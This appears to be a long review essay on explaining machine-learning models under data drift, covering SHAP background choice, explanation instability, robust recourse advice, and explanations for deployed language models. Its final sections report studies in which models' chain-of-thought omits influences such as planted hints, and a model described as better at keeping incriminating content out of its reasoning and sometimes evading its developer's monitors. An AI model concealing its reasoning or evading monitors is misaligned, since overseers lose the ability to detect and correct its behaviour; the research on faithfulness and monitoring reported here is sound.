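When a change in one feature causes others to change, an analyst would like to find the feature that started it. In *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) add time to the data as another variable and use a program to infer a causal graph. A feature with an arrow directly from time has changed in its own right, while a feature further along may have changed only because others did. They use "concept drift" to mean any change in the data's distribution. They explain these changes but don't measure how they affect a model.

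The experiments used two public datasets, one on census incomes and one on Portuguese students, to generate data with a sudden change built in. In one scenario, more women worked in science and technology, and the program drew an arrow from time to occupation in nine of ten runs. In another, inflation changed three financial features, and the program linked all three to time in eight of ten runs. In a third, girls joined a school support scheme, and the program correctly identified the support feature in all ten runs.

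The rest of the graph was often wrong. On the original data without drift, the program got 19 of 38 arrows right for the census and 8 of 26 for the students, where it drew 16 backwards. A graph learned this way may therefore be unreliable input for Zhang and colleagues' method. Komnick and colleagues also did not compare their method with a simpler one. They note that ordinary measures of feature relevance seem to give similar explanations, so the causal graph may add little when the change is large and sudden.

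### An emergency department during COVID-19

The causes of real changes are harder to separate. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues studied 82,402 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained a model on the earlier visits to predict at triage whether a patient would be admitted. Its AUC was 0.856 on 37,367 later visits before the pandemic and 0.826 on 4,726 visits during the pandemic.

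By contrast, average precision, which reflects how many of the patients the model flags are admitted, rose during the pandemic. Duckworth and colleagues explain that a larger share of the people who came needed admission, so the model's flags were more often right, even though it had not become better at telling patients apart.

They also tracked each feature's share of the total SHAP attribution from week to week. Breathing rate, triage category and mode of arrival became more important, while the recorded complaints and the number of existing illnesses became less important. Far fewer people walked in by themselves, which probably explains why mode of arrival became more informative. Because the shares for each patient add up to 100%, a rise in one feature's share lowers others, even if their own contributions have not changed.

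These shares describe what the model relied on, not how much each cause contributed to the loss of 0.03. Duckworth and colleagues say it was difficult to tell whether there were more patients of the kind the model had always predicted poorly, or whether similar patients now had different outcomes. They suggest that breathing rate could give early warning of respiratory illness. Its importance to the model rose in March 2020, but also in December 2019, perhaps because of flu. Two peaks in one year are too few to show how often such a warning would be right.

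The hospital would have been a good place to try a method like Zhang and colleagues', because it learns quickly whether a patient was admitted. It could have reweighted the pre-pandemic visits to match the pandemic's mix of patients, then estimated how much the change in mix alone had lowered performance. The estimate would have been unreliable for kinds of patients who rarely appeared before the pandemic.

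### Checking an attribution on real data

Researchers can check an explanation against the true cause of a performance change in a simulation, but not in real records, which may be why hospital researchers still use simulations, as in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026). Shapley values always add up to the total performance loss, even when they are computed with the wrong causal graph, so the matching total isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

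One check is to repair the supposed cause and see whether performance recovers, as Zhang and colleagues did with older patients. More training data often helps whatever the cause, so a stricter check would compare the result with that of adding the same number of randomly chosen patients. Writing down the expected gain beforehand would also help. If the lender's division is right, a model that has fully learned the new relation should reach 0.86. A result of only 0.79 would suggest that either the repair was poor or the attribution was wrong.

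Organisations also know when some causes occurred. A factory logs when it replaces a camera, and a hospital knows when it changed its triage rules. An analyst who has not seen the log could run the attribution for several periods and name the likely cause of each change. A colleague could then check the answers against the log and count how often the analyst was right, including for periods when nothing happened. Several causes often coincide, as they did in March 2020, so periods with fewer simultaneous causes would make a better test.

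Measurement faults can be checked more directly. A factory can clean the lens and photograph the same products again, which gives it undamaged images like those Decker and colleagues had in their experiments. The lender can retrieve the payment records of 200 applicants again from the original source and rescore the applicants. If the scores hardly change, the feed is not the cause, even if the attribution points to it.

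Outcomes only partly check XPE's explanation. A year later, the lender can compare the estimated loss with the real one, but the total can be right even if the division among features is wrong. For methods that depend on a causal graph, the lender can repeat the calculation with each graph that its experts consider plausible. If the payment feed accounts for most of the loss under all of them, the lender needn't delay the repair because experts disagree about the graph. If the answer changes with the graph, the lender is better off checking the feed by hand before paying for retraining.

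## Do explanations stay accurate when the data or the model changes?

A lender that discovers drift will usually refresh its background data, retrain its model, or both. Either step can change the explanations it gives, even to applicants whose circumstances have stayed the same. Even if the lender does neither, explanations might become less accurate if new cases differ from the training data. Any advice that came with an explanation may also no longer work by the time the applicant has followed it.

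### New background data, opposite explanation

The lender's applicant earns 40,000, has missed two payments and scores 2. Suppose the lender expands into poorer regions and updates its background data. The mean income falls from 50,000 to 30,000, and the mean number of missed payments rises from 0.5 to 1.

| | Old background data | New background data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.5 | 3 |
| Income | 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 | 2 × (4 − 3) = +2 |
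| Missed payments | −3 × (2 − 0.5) = −4.5 | −3 × (2 − 1) = −3 |
| Score | 2 | 2 |

Her income counted against her in the old explanation and counts in her favour in the new one. Both explanations are correct relative to their own baselines, but she could easily and wrongly conclude from the new one that her income is no longer a problem, when earning 15,000 more would still get her the loan.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an even simpler example, a model that adds four inputs. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, a background of zeros gives contributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A background of 100 cases drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 gives −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. All four contributions change sign, and the fourth input's contribution goes from the largest in magnitude to the smallest.

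The same thing happens with real data. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a credit model on the public Give Me Some Credit dataset and explained its output for one applicant who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature when they compared this applicant with all applicants. When they compared the applicant only with other defaulters, income mattered less than late payments and the share of available credit in use, and the contribution of credit use changed sign.

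They also explained a model's valuation of a football goalkeeper. His reflexes, rated 82, raised his value compared with all players, raised it less compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it compared with the best goalkeepers. Only the last comparison would help him decide what to work on. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends more generally that the background should match the question. Someone refused a loan probably wants to know how she differs from people who got one, so a background of approved applicants would suit her better than one of everyone.

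Checking each feature separately may not reveal that the background data has changed. Woźnica and colleagues altered a heart disease dataset while keeping the distribution of each feature almost the same. A plot of the model's average output against one feature had shown a clear rise, which disappeared when they used the altered data with the same model.

*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, says that choosing between the training data and the full dataset has negligible impact if the two have similar distributions. This is reasonable for a model that has just been trained, but the paper does not cover significant distribution shifts, which a lender faces after a year.

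### How much explanations vary when nothing changes

Before attributing a new explanation to drift or retraining, an analyst needs to know how much explanations vary when the model and input stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same explanation software repeatedly on the same model and input, with a new sample of 100 background cases each time. In their opening example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. One run lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. Another lists savings, current account status and credit history.

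The experiments used four datasets and several types of model. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important feature for one type of neural network differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Results were much steadier on two smaller datasets, where the same feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. The size of each feature's contribution generally changed little, but when several features are nearly tied, a small change is enough to reorder them, which can alter a letter that lists the top three reasons.

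Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the software on the smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 cases, but rerunning the software had the larger effect on the two datasets with about 45,000 cases. The researchers could not fully control the software's random choices, so the background sample may not account for all of the variation between reruns.

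Some methods make the numbers steadier, but they have drawbacks. Summarising the background data as a set of typical cases made repeated runs agree more closely. On Give Me Some Credit, though, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full background data by more than the researchers' threshold. Averaging many runs avoids this but multiplies the computing time. One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds each. Storing the random seed makes a refusal letter repeatable, but the main reason in it may then depend on which seed the lender happened to choose.

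### Fraud explanations over four periods

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi directly tested whether the fidelity of explanations declines as data drifts. The study uses the IEEE-CIS dataset of legitimate and fraudulent online transactions in chronological order. Ozechi used the earliest 60% (354,324 transactions) for training and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each.

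The model is an isolation forest, which looks for unusual cases without using fraud labels. It splits the data at random until each case is alone, and unusual cases need fewer splits. Ozechi trained one forest on the original training data and left it unchanged (the static model), then trained four more, each on a single window.

The explanations come from ExIFFI, a method that follows a transaction through the forest's splits. At each split, it divides the number of training cases before the split by the number that remain on the transaction's side, and adds the result to the importance of the feature used. If a split on payment amount leaves 2 of 100 training cases on the transaction's side, the importance of payment amount rises by 50. The method then scales each transaction's importances so that they add up to 1.

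To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced a transaction's five most important features with their medians from the training period and recalculated its score:

$$\text{relative change}=\frac{|\text{new score}-\text{old score}|}{|\text{old score}|}$$

Replacing the feature that ExIFFI ranked most important changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, which strongly suggests that ExIFFI had identified a feature the model relies on.

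The table shows the average change in score when each model's own top five features were replaced.

| Model | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 3.49% | 3.37% | 3.27% | 3.17% | −9.1% |
| Trained on window 1 | 3.28% | 3.08% | 3.06% | 2.93% | −10.7% |
| Trained on window 2 | 3.35% | 2.90% | 3.08% | 3.04% | −9.2% |
| Trained on window 3 | 3.14% | 2.86% | 2.95% | 3.03% | −3.5% |
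| Trained on window 4 | 3.06% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.89% | −5.6% |

The last row casts doubt on Ozechi's conclusion that fidelity declines under drift. The model trained on window 4 had its highest fidelity on window 1, the period furthest from its training data, and its lowest on window 4. If drift reduced fidelity, the pattern should be the reverse. Something about the later transactions seems to have lowered measured fidelity for every model.

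One possible cause is that importance became more spread out. For the static model, the top five features held about 18% of the total importance in window 1 and 17% in window 4. Replacing five features that matter slightly less should change the score slightly less, even if the explanation is perfectly accurate. Because these features hold such a small share, the test also provides little evidence about the other 82% of the explanation. The static model's importance was spread as widely as if it had used 206 to 222 of the dataset's 376 features equally.

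Ozechi then tested whether the static model's explanations still described the decisions of newer models. He measured how much the static model's top five features changed the current model's score, and compared that with the effect of the current model's own top five.

| Window | Current model's own top five | Static model's top five | Static result as share of current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.75 |
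| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.72 |

Five random features changed the score by only about 0.2%, so the old explanations remained informative. But they fell short by about a quarter from the start, and the gap did not grow, which suggests that the change of model matters more than the amount of drift. Part of the gap may come from chance, because two isolation forests trained on the same data would rank features somewhat differently. Training a second forest on the original data with another random seed would show how large that part is.

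The description of the newer models is also inconsistent. According to the methods section, each was trained on a single window, but according to the account of this second comparison, each was trained on all the data up to that window. The figures for the models' own explanations differ between the two tables, so they probably come from different models.

Over the same period, the static model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of frauds it catches, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Yet Ozechi found no concept drift. A separate model trained on fraud labels did not perform significantly worse in any window, and adding the labels did not make it easier to tell new transactions from old ones. However, between 54% and 70% of the input features had changed significantly.

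These results are compatible. An isolation forest flags whatever is unusual, so it can get worse when honest customers start to behave differently, even if the signs of fraud stay the same. But the test with labels could have missed some concept drift. Only about 4% of transactions were fraudulent, so even a large change in how fraud looks would barely affect how well a classifier separates old transactions from new ones.

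Ozechi acknowledges that the study covers one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method. Ozechi recommends regenerating explanations after every model update, which is sensible for current decisions but would be a mistake for past ones. If the March model refused an applicant, the March explanation is still the right one for her, even after the model is updated.

### Comparing two versions of a model

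When a new model gives different explanations, the lender still needs to work out whether the difference matters. Delta-Audit, Hemmat and Fatemi's tool for subtracting an old model's attributions from a new one's, includes several measures intended to help with this. It computes attributions by occlusion, replacing one feature at a time with its average in the training data and recording how much the output falls. For a linear model, this gives the same numbers as the Shapley formula.

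Suppose the lender retrains its model and the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.8, with the original background means still in use.

| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income contribution | −2 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Missed payments contribution | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Her score has fallen even though her income now counts against her less. Each unit of income adds less to a score than before, which lowers the average applicant's score by 1 and hers by 0.8. Her score is therefore closer to the average but further from the threshold.

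The main measures in Delta-Audit are:

- **Magnitude**: the sum of the differences, ignoring signs. Here it is 0.2.
- **Rank overlap**: the Jaccard similarity of the two models' top-ten lists.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence**: how much the features' shares of the total attribution have changed, where 0 means no change. Income's share has gone from 31% to 29%, so this would be close to 0.
- **Behaviour-attribution coupling**: the correlation, across many cases, between the size of the change in attributions and the size of the change in output.
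- **Delta conservation error**: the gap between the summed differences and the change in output. Here it is the gap between +0.2 and −0.8, which is 1.

Hemmat and Fatemi point out that occlusion contributions do not always add up to the output, and they suggest switching to a method whose contributions do when the conservation error is high. Switching would not help the lender, because its contributions already add up to the score minus the baseline. The error of 1 comes entirely from the fall in the baseline. Reporting the change in the baseline alongside the attributions would make the comparison easier to understand.

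Across the 45 comparisons, the largest changes came from settings that affect what kinds of pattern a model can learn. When Hemmat and Fatemi changed the function that shapes a support vector machine's decision boundary, on breast cancer data, the coupling was 0.998, so the cases whose outputs changed most also had the largest changes in attributions. The largest divergence, 0.357, came from deeper boosted trees on the same data. The top ten features stayed the same in five comparisons.

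Some of the figures are less informative than they look. The wine dataset has only 13 features, so it is to be expected that ten of them account for nearly all of the change in attributions. The average magnitude was 36.2 for random forests and 2.2 for support vector machines, but part of this difference may arise because the tool measures different models' outputs on different scales.

Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as risky if the divergence is above 0.15, or if the attributions change substantially while the coupling is below 0.2. They offer these thresholds as reasonable defaults for small tables of data, and did not test whether the flagged updates cause harm. Their experiments also changed a model's settings while keeping the data the same, whereas a lender that retrains monthly usually changes the data and keeps the settings. The lender could set its own threshold by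 training two models on identical data with different random seeds. It would then need to investigate an update only if the difference was clearly larger than the one between those two models.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Retraining can change an explanation even when the new model is no better or worse than the old one. Suppose one version of the lender's model subtracts 3 points for each missed payment, and another subtracts 3 points for each reminder letter. The lender sends one letter per missed payment, so both versions give every applicant the same score and no accuracy test can distinguish them. But interventional SHAP assigns −4.5 to missed payments for the first version and −4.5 to letters for the second, and both explanations have perfect fidelity to the model they explain.

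The difference would start to matter if the lender stopped sending letters. The model that counts letters would then approve people with many missed payments. The explanation would have revealed this problem in advance, so explanations are worth comparing even when two models make the same predictions.

Many equally accurate models can exist for the same data, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set of such models as those whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best model found. Two of these models may have different explanations for the same prediction, and researchers disagree about what this implies for the reliability of explanations. In the lender's case, each explanation reliably describes its own model, but neither shows which feature causes people to default.

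*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between equally good models that use different features to reach the same prediction and those that make conflicting predictions. When a lender replaces a model, conflicting predictions can give the same person a different decision. The systematic review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) found that 35% of the papers it covered dealt with conflicting predictions, and it counts inconsistent explanations as the other widely recognised effect.

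### When retraining invalidates advice

Changes in recourse can cost an applicant money, beyond the confusion that changes in attributions may cause. The lender approves scores of 5 or more, so it tells the applicant to raise her income from 40,000 to 55,000, which would bring her score to 2 × 5.5 − 3 × 2 = 5. She takes a second job to reach that income and applies again a year later. By then the lender has retrained its model, and the weight on income has fallen from 2 to 1.8. Her score is 1.8 × 5.5 − 3 × 2 = 3.9, so the lender refuses her again. She would now need an income of about 61,000. Retraining after the lender deletes someone else's data can have the same effect.

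This update was small by the measures in Delta-Audit, because the ranking of features stayed the same and their shares were almost the same. Advice is more fragile than attributions because it usually recommends the smallest change the applicant could make to qualify, which leaves her exactly at the threshold. Any later change that lowers her score even slightly will push her below it.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, propose giving advice with a safety margin. Their method, ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), looks for a change that would work even for the least favourable model within a plausible range:

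$$\min_{x''}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\bigl(M_\delta(x''),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x'')$$

Here *x* is the applicant's current input and *x″* is the input the applicant would have after following the advice. *M*_δ is the model after its weights change by δ, and Δ is the range of changes to guard against. The loss ℓ is high when the model would still refuse the applicant, *c* measures the burden of following the advice, and λ sets how much that burden counts. The program alternates between finding the worst δ for the current advice and adjusting the advice to account for it.

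To give advice that holds if each weight moves by up to 0.2, the lender has to use the worst-case weights, which are 1.8 for income and −3.2 for missed payments. The applicant then needs an income of (5 + 6.4) / 1.8, or about 63,300. This advice still holds after the retraining, but she has to earn 23,300 more instead of 15,000. If the model does not change, she will have earned 8,300 more than she needed for the loan.

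Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three datasets. The first is a set of about 1,000 German credit records, which also exists in a version with coding errors corrected. The second contains 2,102 small business loans in California between 1989 and 2012, and the third covers 649 students at two Portuguese schools. For each dataset, they trained one model on the original data and a second on changed data: the corrected credit records, loans from a different period, or students from the other school. They then checked whether following advice based on the first model would lead to a favorable decision from the second.

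The table gives their results for logistic regression. "Nearest change" is a standard method for finding counterfactuals, and "actionable recourse" is restricted to changes that people can make. Cost is the total change in the features after rescaling them to a common unit. The last column, cost divided by the success rate, is an added calculation that assumes everyone follows the advice.

| Data | Method | Cost | Still valid for new model | Cost per success |
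|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Nearest change | 1.02 | 54% | 1.9 |
| | Actionable recourse | 0.85 | 53% | 1.6 |
| | ROAR | 3.13 | 94% | 3.3 |
| Business loans | Nearest change | 3.57 | 31% | 11.5 |
| | Actionable recourse | 1.50 | 16% | 9.4 |
| | ROAR | 3.14 | 98% | 3.2 |
| Students | Nearest change | 8.37 | 29% | 28.9 |
| | Actionable recourse | 5.29 | 43% | 12.3 |
| | ROAR | 10.88 | 67% | 16.2 |

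After the model changed, ordinary advice failed for about half of the people in the German data and most of the people in the other two datasets. Nearly all the advice had worked for the original model, so the failures came from the change of model. ROAR was much more reliable, and for the business loans its benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks.

The case for ROAR is weaker on the German data, where it tripled the cost of the nearest change. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the method as achieving robustness without substantially increasing costs, which is hard to reconcile with that result. An average cost per success also hides how effort and success are distributed among applicants. With ordinary advice, about half of the German applicants would make an effort and still not get the loan, while with ROAR everyone would make a larger effort and nearly everyone would get it.

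Later work raises more doubts about how much change ROAR's advice requires. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for reproducing experiments on recourse, recomputed 72 of ROAR's figures, and 36 came within 15% of the originals. The success rates generally matched, but one of the two measures of the change required often did not. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that ROAR changed at least half of a person's features and could require up to 30 times as much change as the paper's own method. For a neural network, the average change could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset, and the paper calls such advice impractical for users. The paper promotes a competing method designed for people who carry out advice imperfectly, but advice that requires this much change is clearly useless.

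### When the world changes and the model does not

Advice can also fail when the lender keeps the same model. Suppose the lender tells the applicant to earn 15,000 more, and she finds extra work that pays that amount. Meanwhile, her main employer cuts everyone's hours, and her original income falls from 40,000 to 35,000. She now earns 50,000 and has a score of 4, so the lender refuses her again. If the lender has also cut the weight on income to 1.8, her score is 3.

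De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem mathematically. They model each person's features as a process that develops over time with some randomness, and the advice as a change that takes effect after a delay. For a broad class of such processes, they reach three main results:

- Nobody can work out the best advice for a particular individual in advance unless the future contains no randomness.
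- The best advice for a group of similar people remains the best if the process is stationary, which means roughly that averages and variation stay the same over time. Otherwise it can change with the date and the delay.
- However large a fixed safety margin is, some trend and some delay exist that will defeat it.

The third result means that the lender needs some idea of how incomes will change to choose a sensible safety margin. Margins can still be useful, because the trend that makes a large margin insufficient may be unrealistic.

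The lender could avoid part of the problem by stating a target ("an income of 55,000") instead of an increase ("15,000 more"). If the applicant meets the target for every feature and the model has not changed, she will be approved whatever the trend. But she has to make up for the lost hours herself, by earning 20,000 more instead of 15,000.

De Toni and colleagues object to simply giving her new advice when she returns, because that advice also takes time to follow. Someone who has spent three years on a degree might then learn that she needs to raise her income by 10%, and the requirements could change again while she does it. The objection is strong for degrees and careers, but weaker for changes that take a few weeks, such as paying off a credit card.

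Their own solution is a program that forecasts. It samples many possible future versions of the person and looks for the easiest change that would work for all of them. They tested it on three datasets, on loans, incomes and reoffending, to which they added artificial trends. The program learned from data up to time 50 and gave advice for people to carry out at later times. The table shows the share of advice that worked. The comparison column gives the best result from six alternatives in each row. This is a demanding standard because nobody would know in advance which alternative to choose.

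| Data | Time | Best method without forecasting | With forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 50 | 92% | 82% |
| Loans | 60 | 65% | 89% |
| Loans | 70 | 66% | 84% |
| Loans | 100 | 39% | 72% |
| Incomes | 100 | 97% | 96% |
| Reoffending | 100 | 87% | 78% |

Forecasting helped most on the loan data, where people could change their income or savings and only income followed a trend. The forecasting method recommended changing income, while the other methods did not. On the reoffending data, the forecasting method underestimated the trend and did worse than the best alternative.

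The 72% for loans at time 100 is an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. That is close to the largest spread possible for that average, so the advice must have worked for nearly everyone in some runs and almost nobody in others. A lender would get only one run and could see either result.

These trends were simulated because real data were not available. Banks have records of people who applied, were refused and applied again, but they rarely publish them. De Toni and colleagues name the lack of real data as a limitation, and it applies to most research on recourse. A single bank could learn a lot by counting how many returning applicants had followed its advice and how many of those it refused again.

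### Whether a lender should honour its advice

Instead of predicting its next model, the lender could promise to approve anyone who follows its advice. Upadhyay and colleagues consider it critical that a bank be able to approve any new application that fully implements the recourse it gave. The applicant may have given up time or savings to follow the advice, and she could not have known that the model would change, while the lender decides when to retrain. Honouring the advice makes the lender bear the consequences of retraining, whereas a safety margin demands more of every applicant who receives advice, including those for whom the original target would have been enough.

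The main argument against a promise is that the lender may have had a good reason to retrain the model. If interest rates have risen and borrowers with a score of 5 now default 12% of the time instead of 4%, honouring 100 old promises means about eight more defaults, which hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. An unlimited promise could also discourage lenders from giving advice at all, or lead them to give advice so demanding that few people can follow it.

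Some advice is also poor to begin with. De Toni and colleagues imagine a university that scores applicants partly by how many books their family owns. An applicant could raise their score by buying 1,000 books without becoming a better student. If the university promised to admit everyone who did this, it would have to act on a flaw in its model.

A time limit would meet many of these objections. The lender could state that its advice is valid for twelve months and use the old model to score anyone who returns within that time. It would have to keep the old model and a record of its advice, but the only extra applicants it would have to accept are those who pass under the old model and fail under the new one. Advice that takes years to follow, such as getting a degree, would need a longer promise or a clear warning that the rules may change.

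It also matters whether the new model is more accurate. If the old and new models are equally accurate, the lender has no evidence that the applicant has become a worse risk, and refusing her is arbitrary. If the new model is clearly better at predicting defaults among people like her, a refusal is easier to defend. To compare the models, the lender needs the outcomes of recent loans. A lender that retrains every month will often not have them yet, and until it does, it is fairer to keep its promise to the applicant.

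## What counts as an explanation when the deployed system is a language model?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, looks up the payment record and writes the decision letter. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The old formula computed one score from two features, while the new system takes in thousands of tokens and produces hundreds, with several database queries in between.

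### Why a fixed list of features fits poorly

Computing Shapley values requires features that a program can replace with background values. Tokens make poor features, because deleting the word "not" changes the meaning of the rest of the sentence, and there is no average document to serve as a baseline. The output is also text rather than a single number. An analyst could explain the probability of the word "refuse", but text the model generated several paragraphs earlier may already have determined the decision. An attribution for that word would also miss a mistake in an earlier step, such as a query for the wrong customer's record.

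Often nobody can list the relevant features in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues describe a model that turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the researchers changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

The same input can also produce different outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives this as one reason to monitor systems after release. An explanation therefore often has to account for how frequently a model does something. In another case from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a model misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max"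 and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 attempts. The comparison is a counterfactual explanation of the model's error rate rather than of a single decision.

### A different model under the same name

Many organisations rent a language model from a provider over the internet. The provider can change the model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and new system prompts among the possible changes. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation.

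Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect such changes. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

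Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared, and the two terms are token *i*'s average log probability in each period. If one token's average changes from −0.5 to −0.7 and the other's from −1.2 to −0.8, *S* is 0.3. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at one OpenAI model's prices.

They tracked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year. The true number could be higher, because they counted a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was far above its usual level.

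Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected models whose parameters anyone can download, so publishing a model does not guarantee that a provider serves exactly that version. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes another detector and acknowledges a similar limit. Detecting a change gives developers a place to start looking when their application misbehaves, but does not identify the cause. For the lender, this means the model's name in a decision record may not identify the model that made the decision.

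### Four possible explanations

If a customer asks why the system refused her, the lender has four places to look.

| Source | What it provides | Cost in production | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The text the model wrote before its answer | Cheap to store, expensive if another model reads it all | Often leaves out influences on the answer |
| Later account | The model's reply when someone asks why | One more query, or $1–2 to test a cause by experiment | Uncertain without a test |
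| Activations | Numbers inside the model as it processes text | Very low for a simple detector | Useful for detection, weak so far for explaining causes |
| Action log | Queries, tool calls and their results | Storage and engineering | High for actions if the log is intact, but no reasons |

### Whether written reasoning mentions the real influences

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks like a ready-made explanation. Researchers test its fidelity, which they usually call faithfulness, by planting hints in the prompt.

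*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical design. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then pick a different option at random and add a line saying that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Models often fail this test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites 2025 research by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had mention rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. These models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

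*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also reports a keyword search in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged hints but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A lender that stored only the answers would lose much of this evidence. The 87.5% does not necessarily measure fidelity, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a model can mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no effect on the answer. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An incomplete explanation is not necessarily false, but the omission matters if the customer wants to know about the missing influence.

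A readable step may also have had no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step affected the outcome. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, agreed with the hinted answer in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it. With the hint, most of its reasoning steps made no real difference. Without hints, the reasoning seemed to have more effect. The models that wrote no extended reasoning had settled on their wrong answers from the start in only 1–3% of responses, compared with 12.4% for the one model that wrote extended reasoning.

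Task difficulty seems to matter too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes reasoning on easy questions as largely superfluous, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* finds that difficulty influences whether the written steps affect the answer. The lender might therefore learn more from the model's reasoning about a borderline application than about a routine one, where the model could have reached the same decision without it.

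The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues studied reasoning models on ordinary requests and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

The reasoning can also mislead a reader who does not know what the model's task was. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models departed from a task that required them to follow their sources. GPT-4o's reasoning mostly discussed the documents' structure without mentioning the departure. Claude Sonnet's mostly assessed safety instead, which would look responsible to anyone who had not seen the instruction. An organisation that keeps the reasoning should therefore keep the instructions with it.

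A new version of a model can also make its reasoning less useful. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a behaviour from the reasoning, had decreased compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease". *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that separates monitorability from fidelity, because reasoning can appear faithful and still omit key factors.

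According to OpenAI, Astra can better control what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, so a model can become harder to monitor without behaving worse. Because monitorability can change between versions, an organisation learns little about the next version by checking the reasoning of the current one.

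Some experts worry that the decline will continue. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can perform more computation without producing text. The experts were mainly concerned that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

Reading a model's reasoning at scale takes a lot of compute. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Using a second, equally capable model as the monitor could double the cost of each request, according to a paper by Google DeepMind researchers on a cheaper alternative.

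### Asking the model afterwards

The lender can also ask the model why it refused the customer. The reply is newly generated text and may give a plausible reason for the decision rather than the actual one. If the provider has changed the model since the decision, the explanation will come from a different model.

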